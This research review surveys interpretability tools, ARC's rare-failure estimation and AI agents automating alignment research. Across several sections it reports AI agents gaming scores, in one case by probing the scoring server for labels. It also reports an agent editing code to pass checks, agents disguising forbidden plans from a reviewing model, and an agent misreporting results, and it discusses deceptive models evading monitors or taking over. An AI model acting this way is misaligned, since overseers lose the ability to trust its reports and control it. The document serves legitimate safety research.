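- Steering measures whether adding the feature to the model's activations makes its answers express the concept. A language model rates the answers from 0 to 4, and the score is the improvement over both an unmodified model and a push in a random direction. An improvement of 2 points scores 50.

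| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features were only about half as good at changing what the model does. OpenAI described the same gap between knowing when a neuron is active and knowing what it is for in the case of its full-stop neuron. The experts' advantage at steering may come partly from how their features were selected, since some are public steering presets, presumably chosen because they steer well.

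Some of the agents' experiments were good. In a search for the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly (about 33) to sentences about cats. Opus 5 then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it and found the expert's feature instead.

More often, the agents designed a sensible experiment but misread the result. On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching texts in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that was more active on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms, chose one that scored 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called this response negligible in its report.

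The comparison with an expert's choice also has some of the problems Haklay and colleagues found. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's feature (88.8 against 85.0). But it was much weaker relative to other features, so its Rank score was only 4 and its average was 64. Whether it is worse than the expert's feature depends on what you want to use it for.

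The models' scores rose with their general ability (rank correlation 0.8). Tan and colleagues didn't test newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better, though it isn't clear how much of the steering gap they would close.

### Reports that their own experiments contradict

An agent's mistakes are harder to see in a research report than in a benchmark, because the reader of a report has only the agent's account of what happened. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent based on Claude Code that checks such reports by running the code behind them. It tests whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether it can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold for other models or data.

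The evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had repeated published studies in ten of them and worked on open questions in another ten, and people had written the other ten. Of the 30, more than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had a problem with the consistency of their reasoning or evidence.

The clearest case is an agent's analysis of the IOI circuit. The usual check is to keep the proposed circuit, disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the network's preference for the right name remains. A complete circuit should keep about 100%, but this one kept −4.2%, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the original paper's conclusion, which would be more harmful than memory inflating a test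 score.

In another report, disabling the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts. A third report gave a correlation of 0.66 but omitted that the agent had computed it on only the first 20 examples. The correlation on all the examples was 0.72, so the agent had not chosen those 20 to make its result look better, but a reader could not have known that from the report.

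People also checked all 30 pieces, using the same list of questions, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the people missed. MechEvalAgent took about half an hour to check an agent's research and an hour to check a person's, while people took 2.2 hours on average. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, or from seeing the code, its agreement with the human judges dropped from above 80% to about 45%.

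This comparison somewhat favours MechEvalAgent, because it ran three times on each piece and recorded a problem if any run found one, whereas only one person checked each piece. The human judges were also three of the paper's own authors. Some of the extra problems are matters of interpretation, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant, but many are easy to confirm, such as missing files and numbers that don't match.

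People still found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one report gave a neuron's effect as an average over a whole task, although the figure came from only one part of it. MechEvalAgent also had faults similar to those it was looking for. In early runs, it sometimes edited the research code so that it could give a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and had a separate agent verify its attempts to reproduce results.

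### Translating activations into text

The agents described so far study a network by experimenting on it from outside. Other tools are language models trained to take activations as input and describe them. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a wider range of such questions and found that these models could handle situations very unlike their training. In one test, a model had learned to play a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The activation oracle named both the goal of the game and the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

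It is hard to tell how much an oracle learns from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. In the word game, for example, anyone could guess "tree" from a hint about leaves and a trunk. The oracle would be right, but it would not have found anything that a person reading the conversation couldn't. The paper proposes improvements to the training, such as better example conversations and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, larger gains are likely to come from finding a better training task that doesn't need labelled answers.

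Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use a task of this kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation, which is a long list of numbers, into a few short paragraphs. The second gets only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the numbers. Both models improve by reducing the error

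average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

which researchers report as the share of variance explained. This is 0 if the second model does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The models start at about 0.3 to 0.4, after some practice on summaries of text, and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score can be computed without anyone knowing what the activation means, so it needs no answer key. But it rewards text that helps rebuild the activation, and such text doesn't have to be true or even readable. In principle, the two models could end up using a private code. The practice on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from normal language keep the text readable, but they don't ensure that it is accurate. When the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, the NLA might name a king whom the passage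 never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check the important claims in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a rhyme to complete, whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half of the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of these lines were odd. The plan described in the text was therefore at least partly real.

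NLAs have also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. The test covered only one misaligned model, so it doesn't show how much such tools help agents in general.

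The most valuable use may be to find thoughts that a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Because nobody can check these thoughts directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs of suspicion varied as expected. The signs appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

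In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work, and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. The team has also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has made good progress on translating activations into text. Monitors that Anthropic runs in production are now based on such tools, though Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A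 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### How this compares with formal explanations

Explanations in words and heuristic explanations answer different questions:

| | Explanation in words | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | What does this part do, or what was the model thinking when it acted? | How often does the network do this? |
| Answer | Text that a person can read | A number |
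| Trained networks explained so far | Parts of large language models | Complete explanations only for tiny networks, written by hand |
| What you have to trust | The models that write and judge the text, and the choice of test cases | The default assumptions, the search that found the explanation, and the description of the inputs |

The Russian answers show why the first kind of question matters. A perfect heuristic explanation could predict how often the model would answer in Russian, but people might not learn from it that the training data were faulty. A few paragraphs from an NLA, some of them probably wrong, were enough to point people to the cause.

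However, a verbal explanation is rarely enough to answer a quantitative question. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a certain feature makes a model more likely to deceive its users. People would then know where to look, but not whether the model deceives users once in a hundred conversations or once in a billion. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to work out how strongly the feature affects the output, how often it is active and what else could cancel its effect. ARC, for example, roughly understands several neurons in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network but can't predict the network's accuracy.

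Tests of explanations in words also assume that the network behaves similarly on inputs that weren't tested, which is the assumption ARC wants to avoid. A correlation over a set of texts, or a patching experiment on 20 prompts, is good evidence only if this assumption holds. The head that attends to the previous word 42% of the time shows how it can fail even without deception. None of these tests is mechanistic by Winer's working definition, although they examine the network's internals.

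A further problem is whether to trust an explainer that is itself a language model. The part of an NLA that writes the text starts out as a copy of the model under study. If that model had learned to conceal something, the copy might describe it misleadingly, and training would correct the description only if the misleading parts made the activation harder to rebuild. Even a good NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain a small but dangerous signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

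Heuristic explanations don't depend on anyone describing the network honestly, although a search that cherry-picks facts could still mislead the estimator. For now, explanations in words are the only ones available for large models, and they are safest when used as leads to confirm with a separate experiment.

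## Using explanations to estimate rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations mainly so that developers can estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train it not to. These are the last steps of the plan that Winer describes for ARC, and they come after a search alongside training has produced the advice. Gradient descent would lower the estimate until it is acceptably small, without anyone having to see the model fail.

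The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A "catastrophe detector" C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. ARC assumes that running the detector on every suggestion and blocking the harmful ones, though simpler, would take too many resources. In an emergency, there may also be no safe action to fall back on.

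Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once. An explanation might trace each of these to a feature in the model that is active on 1 in 100 inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector outputs 1 is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

A failure that happens once in a billion runs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a million test runs. But people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), and at a billion queries a day, this failure would happen about once a day. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating the probability of a rare event without enough samples to observe it.

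Rare failures can also become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center expects that even a very careful deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. If this happened once in a trillion tests, people searching for bad inputs would almost certainly miss it, but a good estimator might not. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because catastrophic plans are complicated and a harmless model is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

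### The 2024 experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating how often a model given random text would have a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its top prediction for what comes next. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of text, including English words, Spanish tokens and Python code ending in a colon, and drew each token independently.

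To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method about as much compute as 65,536 runs of the model. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives an error of around 50%.

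Two of the methods use importance sampling, which tests inputs that produce the rare output more often and gives each hit less weight to correct for this. Suppose a certain word always triggers the output, and it appears in one in a million inputs. You could put the word in half of the test inputs and count each hit as 0.000002 instead of 1. In 1,000 tests, about 500 hits would then give the correct estimate of one in a million. One method adjusts how often each token appears. The other changes whole inputs step by step, so it can also find combinations of tokens that trigger the output.

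The other two methods use activation extrapolation rather than searching for inputs that trigger the output. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on random inputs and splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution.

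Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where lower is better and a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. The simplest method was barely better than always guessing the same number. On the larger models, the version of importance sampling that can find combinations of tokens did best.

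This result counted against ARC's preferred approach, but ARC still has a reason to pursue it. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event, and sometimes nobody can. With SHA-256, for example, nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the presumption of independence still gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability. The experiment also tested only part of ARC's plan. QLD relies on a sample of activations being representative, so it isn't mechanistic by Winer's working definition.

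The task was also artificial. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token, whereas the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### What has followed

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and texts. Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted adjustment because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their score stays finite when an estimate is zero, and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

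They also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten activations passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, nine stages give a probability of 10⁻⁹, although passing any single stage is not rare. After each stage, the method discards the activations that missed the threshold, copies the others and moves the copies at random. A distribution fitted to the model's usual activations keeps the copies realistic.

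On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, and QLD's estimates were too high. The new method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates (which can lead to missed failures) and overestimates (which can lead to false alarms) counted about equally, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tended to overestimate.

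Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to much larger chat models, but asked a different question. They kept the request fixed and estimated how often the model's random answers to it would be harmful. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models:

| Model | Requests where the single "greedy" answer was harmful | Requests where at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful |
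|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy answer takes the most likely token at every step. The researchers estimated the rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs by pushing the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. For instance, this method could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

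This makes importance sampling useful for real models today, but its accuracy for much rarer failures is unknown because the reference values came from only 10,000 samples per request. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses a small set of test queries to forecast how the risk grows as people use a model more. This works if the test queries resemble later ones, so it would not work for Hilton's model that waits for 2032.

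The best mechanistic results are still for random networks. Wu and colleagues' third-order method beat every baseline for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of samples that can be drawn with the same compute. There seems to be no comparable result for a trained network.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

People could know a model's failure rate accurately and still not know which outputs to distrust. For this problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs on which the output looks good for a different reason than in training. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to a diamond kept in a vault and watched by cameras. A model usually predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because the diamond will still be in the vault, but it might make the same prediction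 because someone will tamper with the cameras. Researchers with an explanation of the usual predictions could check whether it also covers the new one.

Winer thinks this would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But in 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Winer couldn't explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Most of ARC's work on it is on hold until ARC better understands why models perform well.

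*MAD Agenda*, an outside attempt to propose such conjectures, warns against confusing the idea with detecting unfamiliar inputs. A model may answer a question on a new subject in the usual way, or answer a familiar-looking question correctly for a bad reason.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on models deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors used the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some detectors were very good on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake. Unlike ARC's version, these detectors don't use an explanation of why the model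 performs well, so the results are only weak evidence about whether ARC's version could work.

### When the error is larger than the probability

An estimator can satisfy the matching sampling principle and still be useless for rare events. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives a typical error of about √(p/N). For a one-in-a-billion event and a million samples, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the probability itself. ARC therefore needs estimators that are much more accurate than sampling on rare events.

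Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wrong assumptions. In the example with 20 features, the estimate was 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features were independent, but the true probability would be 1 in 100 if they were always active together. Even explaining the whole model might not reveal such a correlation, because it could come from the inputs. For instance, angry users might be more likely to type in capitals.

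The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that accurate estimates are impossible in general, since the problem is at least NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution). It hopes instead for estimates that use all the information the training process used. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle, made of clauses that each rule out one eighth of all possible answers. If the puzzle is random and has 100 clauses, a reasonable guess is that (7/8)¹⁰⁰ of answers solve it, or about 1 in 600,000. This guess would be far too low if training selected a puzzle with unusually many solutions. However, the training process must have used some information to select that puzzle, and a search for explanations running alongside training could record it. This argument relies on ARC's riskier assumption, that such a search can find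 explanations in time.

A deceptive model might also misbehave only on an input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a famous cryptographic puzzle. Almost any test distribution would give this input a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be close to zero. ARC says the estimate has to include whatever information the model has about its future inputs, but doesn't yet have a method for doing this.

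### Defining a catastrophe without too many false alarms

The estimator needs a precise definition of catastrophe. ARC's default is to use a weaker but trusted AI system to detect catastrophes. This detector could take more time than the stronger model, question it, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand. It wouldn't have to catch most catastrophes, because even a small chance of catching each one would make the estimated risk higher for a deceptive model than for a harmless one. But if the stronger model could identify catastrophic actions that the detector could never recognise, it could choose those and look harmless.

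False alarms could also hide the difference. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, while a deceptive model reveals its deception in one action in a trillion. The harmless model's score is then 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ and the deceptive model's is 1.001 × 10⁻⁹. No realistic estimator could distinguish these scores. Wu and Hilton say the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. Such a strict definition conflicts with designing the detector to flag everything it can't interpret.

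The estimator can raise false alarms. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and checks that the answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that works layer by layer doesn't account for both answers coming from the same calculation, so it treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time. If the network were built to do something terrible whenever the answers disagreed, the estimator would give a 50% chance of that happening, even though it never could. ARC considers this a fundamental flaw of layer-by-layer methods and hopes to replace them with methods that can detect the repeated calculation.

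The estimator also has to analyse the detector as well as the model, because C(M(x)) is a single computation. If the detector is a language model that sends queries and runs experiments, explaining it may be as hard as explaining the original model.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests asking the estimator about things people would observe. Suppose a chess program sometimes decides not to play well. The estimator would never output "the program isn't trying", but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in those games, because a full explanation has to include how trying makes winning more likely. You could also ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. Christiano expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator's output would never mention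 trying.

The question fails if the model takes over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. You could instead ask what a large investigation would find if it took place at the most revealing moment, with every AI system shut down. Christiano thinks reliable answers would be a huge advance, but "still far from bulletproof". To go further, ARC would have to define the cause of what people observe, such as the diamond itself rather than the picture of it. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but says they are far from complete. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI systems to.

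### Training against the estimate

Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never occurs during training. Adversarial training looks for inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. Using an importance sampling estimate as a training target does essentially the same thing. An estimator that doesn't need such inputs could also reduce failures that nobody has found. This is the main reason Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation after it performed worse than importance sampling.

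However, gradient descent will lower the estimate in whatever way is easiest. Suppose the 20 features are always active together and the advice includes this fact. Training could make the model safer by making the features rarer. It could also change how the weights make the features active together, so that the advice no longer captured the connection. The estimate would then fall from 1 in 100 to 10⁻⁴⁰, but the model would be just as dangerous. In cases like this, training would reward changes that make the advice miss structure in the model. Good average accuracy on random networks does not prevent this.

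One commenter asked Christiano why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a deceptive model can behave exactly like a good one on every training input, so any score based on that behaviour would be the same for both. A mechanistic estimate depends on how the model reaches its answers, so it could penalise reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. ARC would also check its methods against hypothetical models that score well for bad reasons. Mechanistic estimates could therefore be harder to game, but this is untested because ARC doesn't yet have an estimator for trained networks.

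The existing experiments don't test this either. In the imitation test by Wu and colleagues, the network had no behaviour to conceal. The same is true of earlier work they cite, in which Fischer and others used a similar approach to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

Training would also reward the model for catastrophic actions that the detector fails to recognise. ARC plans to make the detector more robust by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose because they look harmless. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and ARC doesn't yet know how to define it.

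## Which steps of alignment research this would automate

ARC doesn't yet have an estimator for trained networks, and it wants AI systems to do much of the work of finding one. AI developers have a similar but broader plan, called automated alignment research, in which AI agents gradually take over the work of making their successors safe.

A project on heuristic explanations has roughly six steps. Someone has to choose a question, define a score for possible answers, search for an answer that scores well, check that the result is real, work out why it works, and apply it to a system that matters. In the white-box contest, ARC chose the question and defined the score, language models did much of the search, and people and models shared the checking.

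### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

The closest experiments so far come from Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The experiments don't involve heuristic explanations, but the agents had much the same job as the models in the contest, which was to propose methods, test them and improve a numerical score.

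In this problem, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Here the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

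If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared their findings and code on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked a combined 800 hours, more than twice what two people could work in a week even if they never slept. They could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, so part of the 0.97 may come from keeping whatever happened to score well on that test set.

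The methods' results on other tasks are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The method relied on the untrained model already tending towards the better answer, and this tendency was too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped, but they tested only a simple one.

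The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model's labels. On the code problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents even extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question at a time and seeing how the score changed. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

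### Ten known failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave agents the more practical task of training small language models out of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each time an agent proposed a training method, another model checked the code for rule-breaking, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The method then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

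The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of the other gives 60%, but closing 90% and 0% gives zero.

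The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and did so on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones in almost all of the automated audits, in which a language model makes up new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so scoring them on several benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot.

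For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a head-to-head test, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

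The methods probably also made the model worse at following instructions. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop with all ten methods probably isn't.

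A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. The true rate may be higher, since the agents and the model that confirmed each case were both Opus 4.8.

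The last experiment is closest to the goal of automated alignment research. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and just over 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score used in this comparison, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result is only weak evidence of the model's alignment in general.

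### Who does each step now

OpenAI measured a wider range of research work in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which covers the company's own use of agents in AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs but only 25% for complex code that runs finished models. These figures measure general ability rather than anything specific to alignment. They suggest that agents can already run many experiments alone, but they don't show whether agents can tell which experiments are worth running.

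Together with the contest and Anthropic's experiments, they suggest roughly this division of labour:

| Step | What AI systems do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Choose methods and directions within a given problem | Choose the problem |
| Define the score | Write test code and invent test scenarios | Decide what counts as success and validate the tests |
| Search | Almost everything, if a program can compute the score | Set budgets and sometimes starting points |
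| Check | Rerun code, look for cheating and find inconsistencies | Design hidden tests and settle disputed cases |
| Interpret | Remove parts to see what matters, and write explanations | Decide whether an explanation is right |
| Apply | Train small models and, in one trial, an early production model | Decide what to release |

The evidence for automation is strongest for the search. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. This suggests that agents don't need experts to tell them which method to try. It doesn't show that agents can choose the question, because people had already chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, and had inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for each benchmark they considered.

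Some guidance helped in the weak-to-strong experiment. Agents given different, deliberately vague starting points made much more progress than agents given none, which soon settled on similar ideas. More detailed instructions made things worse. For example, agents given a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments before running a quick test of whether an idea made sense.

Interpreting the results is still manageable. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and verify if people reward agents only for their scores.

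### Why heuristic explanations might suit automation

A heuristic explanation produces a number, which a program can compare with a reference value to give an agent feedback within minutes. A verbal explanation needs a judge, who may favour explanations that merely sound convincing.

The work is also easy to divide among agents. ARC's matching sampling principle covers every architecture, so one group could work on random recurrent networks while another works on transformers or permanents. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects even very competent AI systems to have trouble dividing up work when there is little calendar time. Updating an explanation after each training step, for instance, can't begin until someone knows how to represent the structure that training adds.

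The third reason is that nobody has to read the explanation, but this applies to only part of the work. If gradient descent finds a trillion numbers that describe a particular network, people can leave them unread, but they still need to understand the estimator that uses those numbers and why its answers deserve trust. So when a language model designs a new estimator, somebody has to understand the theory behind it. People might need to understand that theory only once if the estimator works on many networks, whereas they would have to read a verbal explanation of every new model.

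Heuristic explanations could also help other automated research. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and they list better estimates of rare risks as one possible remedy. If ARC's methods worked on trained networks, they could give the agents a score to optimise in such cases.

ARC's own automation is at an early stage. Its researchers use AI assistance extensively, and *Returning to ARC* announces that ARC is hiring an automation lead. The lead would build better tools, organise how ARC uses AI, and secure access to models and computing power, so that ARC can automate itself as quickly as possible. An undated hiring page from the Alignment Research Center invites expressions of interest from automation engineers but gives no timeline for hiring any.

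Christiano also argues against leaving the work to future AI systems. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Developers might then have months or years to find something else while dealing with many emergencies. AI would help, but he expects people to struggle to take on ambitious projects that nobody has already systematised. On this view, the most useful preparation is to turn the vague parts of the problem into well-defined ones that agents can work on later.

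### The case against handing it over

Defining the score is the hardest part, and it remains mostly human work. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", no settled way to count surprise in a trained network, and no precise definition of a catastrophe. An agent can't hill-climb towards the right definition, because scoring candidate definitions would require first defining what makes one good. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

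AI systems could still speed this work up by looking for cases where a definition proposed by people gives absurd results. Christiano and colleagues rejected their accuracy condition after working out what it implied for problems such as the permanent, and agents are now good at this kind of mathematics. Anthropic's more ambitious hope is to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research project is well chosen. This is still speculative, because the first attempt at production scale failed.

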